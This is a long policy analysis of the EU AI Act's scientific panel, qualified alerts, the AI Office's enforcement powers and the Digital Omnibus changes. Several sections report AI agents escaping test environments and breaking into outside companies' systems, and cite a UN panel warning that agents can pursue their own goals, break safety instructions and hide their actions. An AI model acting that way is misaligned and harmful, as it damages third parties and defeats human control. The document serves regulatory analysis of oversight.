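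The Commission can appoint panel members to run these tests without a separate call for applications. This could save months, and the members who found the problem may be the best people to examine it. But someone who voted for an alert may want the official test to prove them right. When the Commission appoints an outside evaluator, it must consider any contracts the evaluator has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, and the company can object if it thinks the expert lacks independence. No specific rule covers experts who supported the alert, so it would be safer to let other members lead the test.

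If the evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can require better safeguards. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, it can also accept commitments from the company, make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. As worded, the article also lets the Commission restrict or withdraw a model without an evaluation, so the harshest measure has fewer written conditions than a demand for better safeguards. In practice, the Commission would want evaluation results before doing so, because the company could challenge the decision in court as disproportionate.

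The procedure is slow for an emergency. When there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the 2026 regulation allows interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, but only if there is a first indication that the provider has broken the AI Act. The company in the example may have broken no rule, since the extra duties don't apply until its model is in the systemic-risk class. A withdrawal order might then be the only quick option. If the company had already published the weights, the order would come too late, because users could keep their copies.

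### What an alert adds

The Commission doesn't need an alert to use any of these powers. It can act on its own monitoring or on a complaint from a company that builds products on a model, and it has opened a channel for these complaints. In autumn 2026 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about incidents in which their models had broken out of containment. The Commission says the panel contributed questions, but doesn't mention an alert.

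Informal advice of this kind is quicker than an alert and needs no majority. Neither can force the Commission to act, so members who get on well with the Office might see little reason to use an alert.

An alert does force the Office to make a decision. It also leaves a written record that a majority of the experts saw a danger, which would be much harder to forget than a suggestion made in a meeting. If the model later caused harm, officials could not easily claim that nobody had warned them.

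An alert may also widen the Commission's power to demand information. Without one, it can do this to assess whether a provider is complying with the law. After an alert, Article 90 lets it use its powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter", which arguably includes a danger that involves no breach of the law. The model in the example may pose such a danger.

An alert can't extend the AI Act to models the Act doesn't cover. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that it is uncertain whether the law applies to models that escape from a test environment. If it doesn't, the Office might have to close an alert about such a model, however serious the danger.

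### Closing an alert

The Office closes an alert if it decides not to take any measure. The panel's regulation doesn't explicitly require the Office to give reasons, hear the panel first or tell the AI Board. It also doesn't specify how senior the official who closes an alert must be.

The Office has stricter duties in less important cases than when it handles a qualified alert. It must give reasons when it refuses the panel a document or turns down a national authority's request for the panel's help. The Commission must adopt a formal decision to end proceedings that could have led to a fine. If a business customer's complaint started the proceedings, that company has the right to comment before they end, but the 31 or more experts who voted for an alert do not.

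Providers also have better protection. A recital reproduced by Springlex gives them the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance law, including the rights to learn the exact grounds for a measure and, except in urgent cases, to respond before it is taken. These rights are fair because a measure can cost a company a lot of money. But, like court review, they make doing nothing the easier choice for a cautious official.

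General EU law might fill part of the gap. The Treaties require legal acts to state their reasons, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the administration to give reasons for its decisions. Since an alert is closed after a decision not to act, the panel could argue that it deserves an explanation. The Commission could reply that closure is an internal step that changes nobody's legal position. The regulation could have avoided this dispute by requiring a short statement of reasons.

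Nothing in the regulation prevents the panel from issuing a second alert about the same model. New evidence would make the second alert stronger, but the experts might struggle to tell what evidence was missing if the Office hadn't explained why it closed the first.

### Should alerts be public?

It is unclear whether alerts are among the "opinions or recommendations" that the Secretariat must normally publish. They could count as opinions, because they set out the panel's view of a model and issuing them is one of the panel's official tasks. But the regulation covers alerts in a separate chapter that doesn't mention publication, and the secure interface suggests that the regulation's drafters expected alerts to be confidential, at least at first.

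There are good reasons to keep some alerts secret. An alert about the model in the example might describe the request that defeats its safeguards, and publishing that would give criminals instructions. Alerts may also contain trade secrets from a provider's documents. If the Office had to publish everything it received, providers would have even more reason to resist requests for documents.

A false alarm could do damage too. Thirty-one experts can be wrong, particularly if most of them rely on three colleagues. Customers might abandon a small company's model within days of a public warning and not return even if the Office later found nothing wrong. Panel members who expected this might become too cautious to vote for any alert. The standard of suspicion can stay low partly because an alert doesn't amount to a public accusation.

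The Office also needs discretion over whether to act. Its safety unit is small, and a duty to open a full evaluation after every alert would let the panel decide how the unit spends its time. Some alerts will concern risks that a provider has already fixed or that the Office is already investigating, and closing them may be the right decision.

These reasons support delayed or partial publication much better than they support never publishing. Once it had closed an alert or finished its investigation, the Office could publish the alert's date, ground and outcome. It could leave out the technical details, and the company's name if the alert had proved unfounded. Even an annual count would show what share of alerts the Office had acted on.

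Secrecy is an even weaker reason for not telling the panel why the Office closed an alert. Panel members have already signed declarations of confidentiality, so the Office can give them its reasons without making those reasons public. Documents restricted to three people might need a separate note, but the Office could explain most closures to all 60 members.

If the provider faces a fine, it can read the documents mentioned in the Commission's preliminary findings, after any necessary redactions. Its general right to see the file doesn't cover the panel's internal documents or correspondence, so members can disagree frankly in their drafts without worrying that a company's lawyers will quote them. The alert might also be withheld as correspondence, unless the Commission mentions it in its findings.

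### Remedies for outsiders

Anyone who lives in the EU can ask the Commission for a copy of an alert under the EU's access-to-documents law, Regulation 1049/2001. The Commission normally has 15 working days to reply and can take another 15 in exceptional cases. If it refuses, the applicant can ask it to reconsider and then complain to the European Ombudsman or go to the EU's General Court.

The Commission can refuse to release a document that would harm public security or international relations, however strong the public interest in it. It can also withhold documents to protect commercial interests or investigations, unless an overriding public interest outweighs the harm. A full alert about an American company's hacking model could fall under all four exceptions. A list of alerts' dates and outcomes would be much harder to withhold, so a journalist might do better to ask for that first,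 and could do so without knowing that a particular alert existed.

The European Ombudsman investigates poor administration and can inspect the Commission's files. A complaint about a long series of information requests, or about a closure without reasons, would fit that role well. The Ombudsman can't force the Commission to reopen an alert, but a critical finding would be public and hard to ignore. Members of the European Parliament can also ask the Commission how many alerts it has closed, which is free and may be the quickest route.

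An action for failure to act is, in theory, the strongest remedy. The person or institution bringing it must first call on the Commission to act, and can go to the Court of Justice or the General Court if the Commission hasn't defined its position within two months. A court could not order the Commission to withdraw a model just because the panel had sent an alert, since measures are optional. But the Office has a duty to process an alert and decide what to do with it, and a court could find that it had failed in that duty if it left one unanswered for six months.

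Few people could bring such a case. Member states and the Parliament can, but private individuals can do so only over acts that concern them closely, which would be difficult to show for someone who merely feared a dangerous model. The panel probably can't sue either, since it is an advisory group without legal personality. The Commission could also end the case by closing the alert, because it would then have defined its position. A challenger would then have to contest the closure instead, and would first need to persuade the court that closing an alert has legal effects.

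A government that knew about the alert could ask questions earlier through its seat on the AI Board. But the Office has to inform the Board only when it intends to act, so the governments with the best chance of challenging a closure may never hear about it. If the duty to report on document requests also covered closed alerts, that would fix the problem without making anything public.

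## What have the two bodies done so far?

By early December 2026 the AI Office had sent formal questions to AI companies, but the Commission had not opened proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic over the incidents that summer in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. The scientific panel had met at least three times, but there was no public sign that it had issued a qualified alert or an opinion. The Commission had meant to rely on the panel's alerts during the year before its own enforcement powers began, but it appointed the members with only two months of that year left.

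| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 June 2025 | The Commission invites experts to apply to the panel |
| 2 August 2025 | Providers' duties begin |
| 14 September 2025 | Applications close |
| 1 June 2026 | The Commission appoints the panel |
| July 2026 | OpenAI discloses that its agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| Late August 2026 | The Commission sends requests for information to AI companies |
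| 21 September 2026 | The UN's scientific panel publishes its assessment of the Hugging Face breach |
| 9 October 2026 | The EU panel holds a special meeting on loss of control |
| October 2026 | The Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents |
| 23 November 2026 | The EU panel holds its second regular meeting |
| 4 December 2026 | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January |

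### The year without a panel

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, published by the news service MLex on 23 July, that the Commission would use the panel's alerts to monitor models until August 2026. Officials thought that from August 2025 the AI Office could act on an alert, although it had few formal tools for doing so. The Commission also hoped the prospect of alerts would encourage companies to sign the voluntary Code of Practice that summer.

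The Commission adopted the panel's rules in March 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), it invited applications only in mid-June and accepted them until 14 September, six weeks after the duties began. It then took another eight and a half months to appoint anyone. The panel therefore had no members for ten of the twelve months, so nobody could have sent an alert during that time.

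It is hard to know how much this mattered. In spring 2026, when the AI Office was struggling to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model, an alert could have put the experts' view of the model on record. But the Office still couldn't have forced Anthropic to cooperate.

OpenAI had another incident in May, when its models escaped from a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) says the Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not submit the report the AI Act required. A panel appointed on time might not have heard about the incident either, since its members do not receive incident reports directly and would have had to learn of it from the Office or from outsiders.

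### Why did the appointment take so long?

The European Commission gave no reason for the delay when it announced the appointments, and no official explanation seems to be public. The selection was complicated because hundreds of people had applied, as Zenner reported, and officials had to meet the national quotas. The European Commission's (2025) call for applications also required candidates to update their declarations of interest before appointment, which could have reopened checks that officials thought they had finished.

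The national quotas probably don't explain the whole delay. Applications for the Advisory Forum also closed in September 2025, and the Commission appointed both bodies on the same day. The Commission aimed for geographical balance on the Forum too, but it could have appointed the Forum without first filling the panel's 60 seats within their country limits. A shared cause is therefore more likely, such as a shortage of staff to process the applications or a wish to announce both bodies together.

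In April 2026, 30 organisations, including Amnesty International and Statewatch, complained to the AI Office's director that they had asked several times about the Forum's timetable without getting enough information. They pointed out that the Forum could have advised on the changes to the AI Act that lawmakers were negotiating at the time. The letter didn't cover the panel, but the Office's silence about the Forum's delay makes it seem less likely that its silence about the panel's delay was an oversight.

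Officials may have put other work ahead of the panel. At its meeting on 20 March 2026, the AI Board discussed the Digital Omnibus, a code on labelling AI-generated content and ways to encourage companies to adopt AI. The European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026) doesn't mention the panel, although applications to join it had closed six months earlier. That source is a short news item, so it is weak evidence of what officials were working on, and nothing public suggests that anyone delayed the panel on purpose.

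### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). On 18 September Google announced that one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, after guessing login details that it took to be part of the exercise.

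The public learned of these incidents from the companies. It is unclear whether OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach before publishing its account, but the RubyGems case shows that the Office couldn't rely on receiving a report. The duty to report serious incidents had applied for nine months by then, but companies did not risk a fine for ignoring it until August 2026.

### What the Commission asked

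The Commission sent its first formal requests for information within about four weeks of gaining its powers. Soares cites an Agence Europe report that more than 30 providers received them. The Commission asked developers of the most advanced models about security, testing by outsiders and how they monitor their models after release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The Commission separately pressed providers that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

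OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents. Euronews reported on 14 October that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. This is one of the few judgements by the Office on the public record, and it went against the companies. But it concerned the quality of their documents, which is much easier to criticise than the safety of a model.

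The European Commission says that since the special meeting on 9 October, panel members have contributed to the requests for information sent to both companies. The Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. According to Uuk's summary of a November report in the news outlet Rapporteur, the Commission also wanted to know about signs that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

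It is unclear how much the experts shaped the requests. If the Office had sent all its questions by the time of the Euronews report, the panel had at most five days to contribute. The Rapporteur article describes a request for additional information, which could mean a second round with more time for the panel's suggestions. The Commission hasn't published the requests or said which questions came from the panel.

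Both companies had replied by early December. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that officials were "currently assessing" the answers and had so far sent only requests for information. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings in December or January. Opening proceedings would commit officials to an investigation that could end in a fine, but it would not mean that the Commission had found a breach.

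Some critics want the Commission to move faster. Uuk says information requests are a necessary first step but can't enforce the AI Act by themselves. One weakness is that the requests rely on companies to describe their own failures. OpenAI knows how many times its models have escaped only if it noticed each time, and the Office has few ways to check the number.

The Office has started to look for better evidence. On 27 November it invited proposals for a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations, in which outside testers have much the same access to a company's models, systems and staff as an employee would, over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* raises questions that matter for independence, including what evaluators may publish, on what grounds a company could delay or redact a report, and whether a regulator such as the AI Office should grade the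 evaluators. Access to incident records and to models that a company uses only internally is also up for discussion.

The call cites principles written by Apollo Research, whose co-founder Marius Hobbhahn sits on the panel, as an example of what to submit. This is reasonable, since few organisations have done this kind of work, but it also means that a panel member's organisation is helping to define a standard the Office may later use to judge that organisation.

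### Does the AI Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

The doubt comes mainly from Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development on a model before its provider places it on the market. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so a company could argue that an accidental escape is still exempt.

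The Commission reads the law more broadly. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. On this view, a company can't wait until just before release to consider whether its model might escape. Stan (2026) likewise writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the new powers allow the Commission to evaluate models before release.

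Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there was no clear consensus. He describes the AI Act as product legislation, built around the moment a company places something on the market. A model that has never reached the market but has broken into a real company's computers doesn't fit this scheme well.

Much may depend on which model escaped. If the provider was already selling it in the EU, an exemption for work done before release shouldn't apply. If the provider released it later, the Commission could argue that the duty to assess its risks had covered the earlier tests. The Commission's case is hardest to make if the provider never released the model.

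Regulators could get around the problem by focusing on the company's risk management instead of the escape. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic have advanced models on the market and have signed the Code of Practice, which commits them to reassess risks after serious incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators check whether the companies have kept these commitments.

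This approach would also help because the Hugging Face breach happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to impose fines took effect. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the Commission can't punish conduct from before that date, even though the duties already applied. The Commission could more easily penalise a failure to correct the risk assessment afterwards, or a misleading answer to its questions.

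Choosing a remedy is also difficult. Pandit considers restricting a model's access to the market one of the strongest tools in the Act, but a provider can reply that it has shut the model down and moved on to another. He suggests that regulators could instead require limits on internet access until the company has fixed the safety problem. That would address the cause more directly, but it would also regulate how a company runs its own tests, and the Commission's authority to do that is in doubt.

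Whether a model broke out, what it did next and which safeguards failed are questions of fact that don't depend on whether Article 2(8) applies. Gori raises a related question about blame: whether a company can simply say it didn't want an escape, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent one. Answering that takes technical experts as well as lawyers.

### What the panel has done

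The panel met Commissioner Henna Virkkunen at the special meeting on 9 October, at least ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach. According to the European Commission, the meeting covered the loss-of-control incidents and two technical trends: monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors.

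The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November, at its second regular meeting. In the morning the AI Office described its first enforcement actions. In the afternoon the members, who had been appointed nearly six months earlier, were still discussing the scope of their initial work on testing methods, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

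No qualified alert, panel opinion or rules of procedure appear to be public. Neither the Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, nor its account of the November meeting mentions any. The page does offer the members' biographies and declarations of interest for download, so the Commission has met that transparency requirement.

It is a little surprising that the panel's rules of procedure are missing, since the Advisory Forum adopted its own at its second meeting, on 16 November, and the AI Board endorsed new ones two days later that provide for an elected chair. The panel may have adopted rules that the Secretariat hasn't published yet. Until they are published, outsiders can't know how the panel would organise a vote on an alert.

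In November, the panel's chair and vice-chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Nicolas Moës, attended meetings of the Forum and the Board to discuss how the three bodies could work together. National governments were represented at the Board meeting. The published accounts cover only this cooperation, not the experts' views on any particular model.

### The UN panel's assessment

The UN has its own scientific panel of 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly. On 21 September 2026, the panel published an assessment of the Hugging Face breach, about two months after OpenAI disclosed it. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the experts drew an immediate lesson about neglected cybersecurity and a more serious one about training. They warned that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions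 and hide what they have done.

They concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could reliably control AI agents, particularly as agents become more capable. They didn't predict a severe loss of control, but they didn't consider the uncertainty a reason to relax either. They separated what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents, which makes it easier to accept their findings about the incident while disputing their view of future risks.

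The UN panel's working arrangements are a large part of the comparison. Its secretariat provides administrative support but doesn't direct the scientific work, and the UN doesn't review or approve the panel's findings. The EU panel's Secretariat includes AI Office staff, and it can withhold an opinion to protect the EU's "strategic interests". There is no evidence that it has done so, but the UN experts didn't have to consider that possibility.

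Lack of time doesn't fully excuse the EU panel's silence, because the Commission adopted the panel's rules five months before the General Assembly created the UN panel. Yoshua Bengio sits on the EU panel and co-chairs the UN panel. He signed a blunt public statement about the breach, so his membership can't explain why the EU panel stayed quiet.

The UN panel had an easier job in some respects, though. It exerts influence mainly by publishing reports, and nobody can be fined as a result. An EU alert has to name a concrete risk from a particular model, so a general warning about how developers train agents would probably be too broad. The EU panel could give that warning in an opinion instead, and if the Office shared the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, it might have better evidence than the UN panel had.

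### "Well equipped", or not yet enforcing?

In an interview on the day of the panel's special meeting, Virkkunen said that the safety of very capable models was a hot topic and that "we in Europe are well equipped for that", according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). She based this on the AI Act, which she said covers a model's whole life cycle. In September, a Commission spokesperson had said that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

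These statements describe the law and do not establish that any model is safe. Virkkunen herself told the Financial Times in November that incidents like the Hugging Face breach were likely to recur. Still, the interview took place before the companies had answered the Commission's questions and while lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied. It would have been more accurate to say that Europe had strong legal powers and was about to find out how far they extended in practice.

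Three civil-society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote an open letter to the European Council, where the EU's heads of state and government meet. Two MEPs and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell supported it. The signatories want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, to impose fines and remove models from the market. Uuk reported on the letter on 24 November.

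The letter doesn't dispute that the Commission has these powers. Its most useful proposal is that the EU should be able to check what providers declare about themselves, such as how much computing power they used or how their models performed in tests, because the AI Act's strictest duties depend on those declarations. The signatories also want the EU to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and they argue that their plan would benefit European companies.

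The MEP Brando Benifei takes a position between Virkkunen's and the signatories'. He told Soares that the AI Office already has the powers it needs, from testing models to recalling them, but that the Commission must give it political backing, money and expertise. Both sides could probably accept his description of the law, but they would disagree about whether the Commission is doing enough with it. A few months of information requests are not enough evidence to resolve that disagreement.

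The letter also creates a small complication for the panel, because Moës, its vice-chair, has led The Future Society. Panel members may hold opinions on enforcement, and an organisation's letter isn't a statement by everyone who has worked there. But OpenAI's lawyers would certainly notice the connection if the panel later issued an alert about the company.

### What the panel's silence could mean

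The panel has probably not sent an alert. It might have sent one in secret, since nothing clearly requires the Secretariat to publish alerts. The Commission's news item about the panel's work mentions only its questions, which is weak evidence against a secret alert because officials might have left one out.

By October the panel had a good reason not to issue an alert, because the Office was already questioning both companies and members could suggest better questions more quickly than they could gather the 31 votes an alert needed. An alert might still have strengthened the Commission's legal right to ask those questions, but members may reasonably have left that to the Commission's lawyers.

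This explains the summer less well. OpenAI disclosed the breach in July, when the panel already had 60 members, and the formal questions about the incidents apparently came in October. An alert would have been most valuable in early August, because it would have forced the Office to decide whether to act.

Inexperience probably explains much of that period. The members had been in post for less than two months, lived in many different countries and had not yet met in person. They would have needed to agree on a text in August, when much of Brussels is on holiday, using an untried procedure. Their November agenda suggests they were still getting organised. This explanation will become less convincing with time and will be barely plausible by mid-2027.

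The panel might also be reluctant. Members might fear a public dispute with a company whose cooperation they need for their research, or they might not want to embarrass the Office so early in their terms. Some might doubt that the incidents amounted to a concrete risk for the EU, which would be a scientific judgement and no cause for concern. No member has publicly complained of pressure, and there are no reports of a failed vote or a withheld opinion, but outsiders could not yet tell a reluctant panel from a slow one.

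If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic this winter, an alert from the panel about the same incidents would add little, and we could no longer learn much from the lack of one. A dangerous model that the Office isn't already investigating would be a better test of the panel, because nothing would happen unless the experts issued an alert first.

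## What did the simplification drive change in the two bodies' powers?

The simplification drive gave the AI Office more to supervise and stronger tools to do it, but left the scientific panel almost unchanged. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed companies' duties for high-risk AI systems by a year or more. The AI Act treats these systems, such as software that screens job applicants, as a serious threat to safety or rights. The Omnibus didn't reduce the duties on providers of general-purpose models or change the rules on qualified alerts, and it added no guarantee of independence for the Office.

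### From the Draghi report to the Omnibus

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report for the Commission on why Europe's economy was falling behind America's. He partly blamed complex and overlapping rules for holding back technology companies. The Commission responded in January 2025 with the Competitiveness Compass, an economic plan that promised to cut companies' administrative burden by at least a quarter.

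In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposal for an AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have made it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by AI and let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Its withdrawal did not reduce the AI Office's powers, but it removed a possible source of evidence that didn't depend on a regulator.

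In July 2025 more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years, for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Within days, a Commission spokesperson ruled out any pause. But the proposal the Commission sent to Parliament and the Council of the EU on 19 November would delay the rules for high-risk systems, though not the duties on general-purpose models.

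Under that proposal, the high-risk rules would have started some time after the Commission confirmed that technical standards or other guidance were ready, and by a set date at the latest. The Commission would therefore have decided when companies' duties began by judging its own preparations. Denmark and Ireland preferred fixed dates in comments that the Council collected from member states in February 2026, before its negotiations with Parliament began. Lawmakers later chose fixed dates.

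The first reactions to the proposal from the left of Parliament and digital-rights groups were hostile. The Social Democrats said it "would recklessly undermine the EU's digital legal framework", according to Agence Europe's *Omnibus simplification package marks start of long battle over EU’s digital framework*. That criticism covered the whole package, which also included changes to data-protection law. Political agreement on the AI part came in early May 2026, while the wider proposal was still under negotiation, according to the French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2026).

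Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law came into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

### Before and after

| Subject | Before 27 July 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on high-risk systems | From 2 August 2026 for sensitive uses such as hiring; from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products | From 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
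| Duties on general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Assessing the Code of Practice | The AI Office and the AI Board did it together | The Commission does it, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion |
| Competence over AI systems | The Office could supervise systems whose provider had also built the model | The Office is the only enforcer for these providers, and for providers of AI in very large platforms and search engines, with exceptions |
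| Inspections of AI system providers | General powers from market surveillance law | Detailed rights to enter premises, copy records and question staff |
| Commitments on AI systems | No specific procedure for the Office | The Office can make them binding |
| Fines over AI systems | No specific procedure for the Office | Fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, plus daily penalties |
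| The panel's role (Article 68) | Advises the Office and can warn it | Unchanged |
| Qualified alerts (Article 90) | The panel may send them about models | Unchanged |
| Independence of the Office | No specific guarantee | No specific guarantee, but a promise of "adequate resources" |

Since 2 December 2026, the law has also banned companies from selling AI systems made to produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems without reasonable safeguards against foreseeable misuse of this kind. So the Omnibus wasn't purely deregulatory, though it exempted machinery makers from most of the AI Act. They will have to follow AI rules in machinery law instead.

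National governments, through the Board, used to share responsibility for judging whether the Code of Practice covers the AI Act's duties for model providers. They now only advise the Commission. The Commission also lost its power to give the Code general validity across the EU, which would have required a procedure involving the member states. The European Parliament and Council justified this second change by pointing to the Code's limited legal effect. But the finding on whether the Code is adequate affects every company relying on it, and the Commission can now make that finding with less outside involvement.

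### What the Office gained

The Omnibus gave the AI Office sole power to enforce the AI Act against a company, as the chatbot's provider, when it sells a chatbot built on a model it trained. The same applies if one company in a group builds the model and another builds the chatbot. Before the Omnibus, the Office could already supervise such chatbots, but the law didn't clearly exclude national authorities. Those authorities remain responsible for AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure, systems used in the administration of justice, and some systems provided by police, border authorities and banks.

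Most of this extra work will not begin until December 2027. Until then, the Office will mainly check that these systems comply with the AI Act's bans and its transparency rules, such as the duty to mark AI-generated images. After that, it will also have to judge whether high-risk systems are accurate, secure and properly documented, and their providers will report serious incidents to it.

The new inspection powers could give the Office evidence beyond a company's own written answers. Its officials may enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy data, ask staff for explanations and seal rooms. If national law requires a warrant, a judge can ask why the Office suspects a breach, but can't demand its case file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can rule on whether the Office's decision was lawful.

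These powers apply to AI systems. Articles 91 to 93, which cover general-purpose models, include no comparable right to enter a building. The Office can use what it learns in an inspection for any purpose under the AI Act, so files it finds while investigating a chatbot might help in a case about the underlying model. A company would probably argue that the Office was getting around the limits on its powers over models. The Office also can't use these powers to inspect premises outside the EU, such as a laboratory in California.

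The Commission had wanted to define the Office's enforcement powers over AI systems, including the power to impose fines, later in its own implementing act. The European Parliament and Council instead wrote most of these powers into the AI Act, as Articles 75a to 75d. This helps protect the Office's independence because the Commission can't remove those powers by changing its own rules, although it still controls the staff who would use them.

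The new articles also make it harder for the Office to drop a case without the public knowing. If the Office opens an investigation into an AI system and finds no grounds for a decision against the company, it must close the case by a formal decision. Article 75d, read literally, requires the Office to publish that decision, including the company's name and the main content. An official who had played down a danger would then have to defend the result in public. The Office could still avoid this by never formally opening an investigation, because it may request information and carry out inspections before doing so.

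The simplification drive gave national authorities a stronger right to a response from the Office than the scientific panel has. An authority that suspects a breach by a system under the Office's control can ask the Office to look into it. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and, within four months, either announce that it will act or explain why it won't. The panel has no express right to an explanation when the Office closes an alert. Lawmakers could have required such an explanation in Article 90 when they amended the Act.

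### New conflicts for the Office

The Omnibus also gave the Office new ways to help the companies it regulates. It can now run an EU-level "regulatory sandbox", a programme in which companies develop and test AI systems under supervision before selling them. The Commission planned to open one in 2028. A sandbox lets regulators see problems early, but officials who have spent months helping a start-up with its product may find it harder to conclude later that the product is unsafe.

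A similar problem could arise with the outside assessment that some high-risk systems need before they go on the market. The Office is now responsible for this assessment, and approved testing bodies will do the work on the Commission's behalf. If a system passed and then caused harm, the Office would have to investigate a product that the Commission's own assessors had cleared. This should be rare, since the systems affected are mostly biometric ones, such as some facial-recognition software.

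The Office can reclaim the full cost of its work on an AI system from a company that has broken the rules. Fines go to the EU's general budget, but the new articles don't specify whether recovered costs return to the Office. If they do, finding a breach would leave the Office slightly better off than finding none. This incentive is probably weak, and it would counteract the pressure to go easy on companies.

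Staffing is a bigger concern. The Commission estimated that the new tasks would need 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff. The 53 posts equal more than a third of the Office's size in spring 2026, and the Omnibus doesn't guarantee any of them. If the other 38 aren't filled, managers will have to spread the staff they have across more work. Complaints about chatbots and image generators will be frequent and public, while a dangerous ability in a new model may go unnoticed until someone looks for it, so model testing could easily end up short of staff.

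None of these changes protects the Office's officials from instructions. Elsewhere, though, the Omnibus expressly preserves the independence of national bodies that protect fundamental rights, in the revised Article 77. AI systems used by EU institutions also remain under the European Data Protection Supervisor, whose independence EU law guarantees. The Commission's own use of AI therefore has a more independent supervisor than OpenAI's chatbot, which the Office supervises.

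### What changed for the panel

The only change aimed directly at the panel concerns fees. Member states can ask its experts for help, such as advice on a hiring tool, and may have to pay for it. The Commission was originally supposed to set a separate scale for these fees. Under the revised Article 69, member states pay the same rate as the Commission. This is simpler and makes costs easier to predict, but it doesn't affect what the experts may investigate or conclude.

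The panel's remit shrank somewhat relative to the Office's. The Office now has much more responsibility for AI systems, but the panel can still send alerts only about models. Suppose several panel members discover that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice because of how its provider connected it to a database. If the underlying model is sound, Article 90 probably doesn't cover the problem, and they would have to report it as ordinary members of the public.

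Article 75a also lets the Office appoint independent outside experts and auditors, as well as specialists from national authorities, for expertise on AI systems. The article doesn't mention the panel, though the Office may still ask panel members to help. The Office can choose its advisers case by case, and those who aren't on the panel have no right under Article 90 to warn it about something it hasn't asked about.

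### The case for the changes

The Commission's main argument for the delay was that the high-risk rules weren't ready. The AI Act requires companies to make high-risk systems accurate and robust, for example, but relies on technical standards for the details. The bodies writing those standards were late, and many countries had not named the authorities that would enforce the rules. Without the delay, companies would have had to guess how to comply, then perhaps redo the work when the standards appeared. The Commission estimated that the whole proposal would save between €297 million and €433 million.

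This also explains why the duties on models survived. They had already applied for more than three months when the Commission made its proposal, and the Code of Practice gave providers a way to comply. Lateness was a poor reason to suspend rules that companies were already following. Political reasons may have mattered too, but the official justification is consistent with the Commission's choice of which rules to suspend.

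The main argument for a stronger AI Office was consistency. Without a stronger Office, national authorities could reach different conclusions about the same chatbot, and a company could face several investigations into one fault. The Office also supervises the models these products are built on, so it's well placed to tell whether a fault comes from the model or the product. Giving work to a central regulator can therefore count as simplification even though it makes that regulator more powerful.

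The case for delay is strong, but the public authorities' failures harmed people exposed to high-risk systems, who had to wait longer for protection, rather than companies. The standards process is also hard for outsiders to follow, so they may struggle to find out why if the standards are late again. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission in November 2026 to make the process more transparent.

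### The case against

For some products, the delay will last beyond the new dates. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, and selling one unit before the deadline is enough to cover later copies of the same type and model. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same version for years without meeting the new requirements. If public authorities are meant to use the system, its provider has to comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

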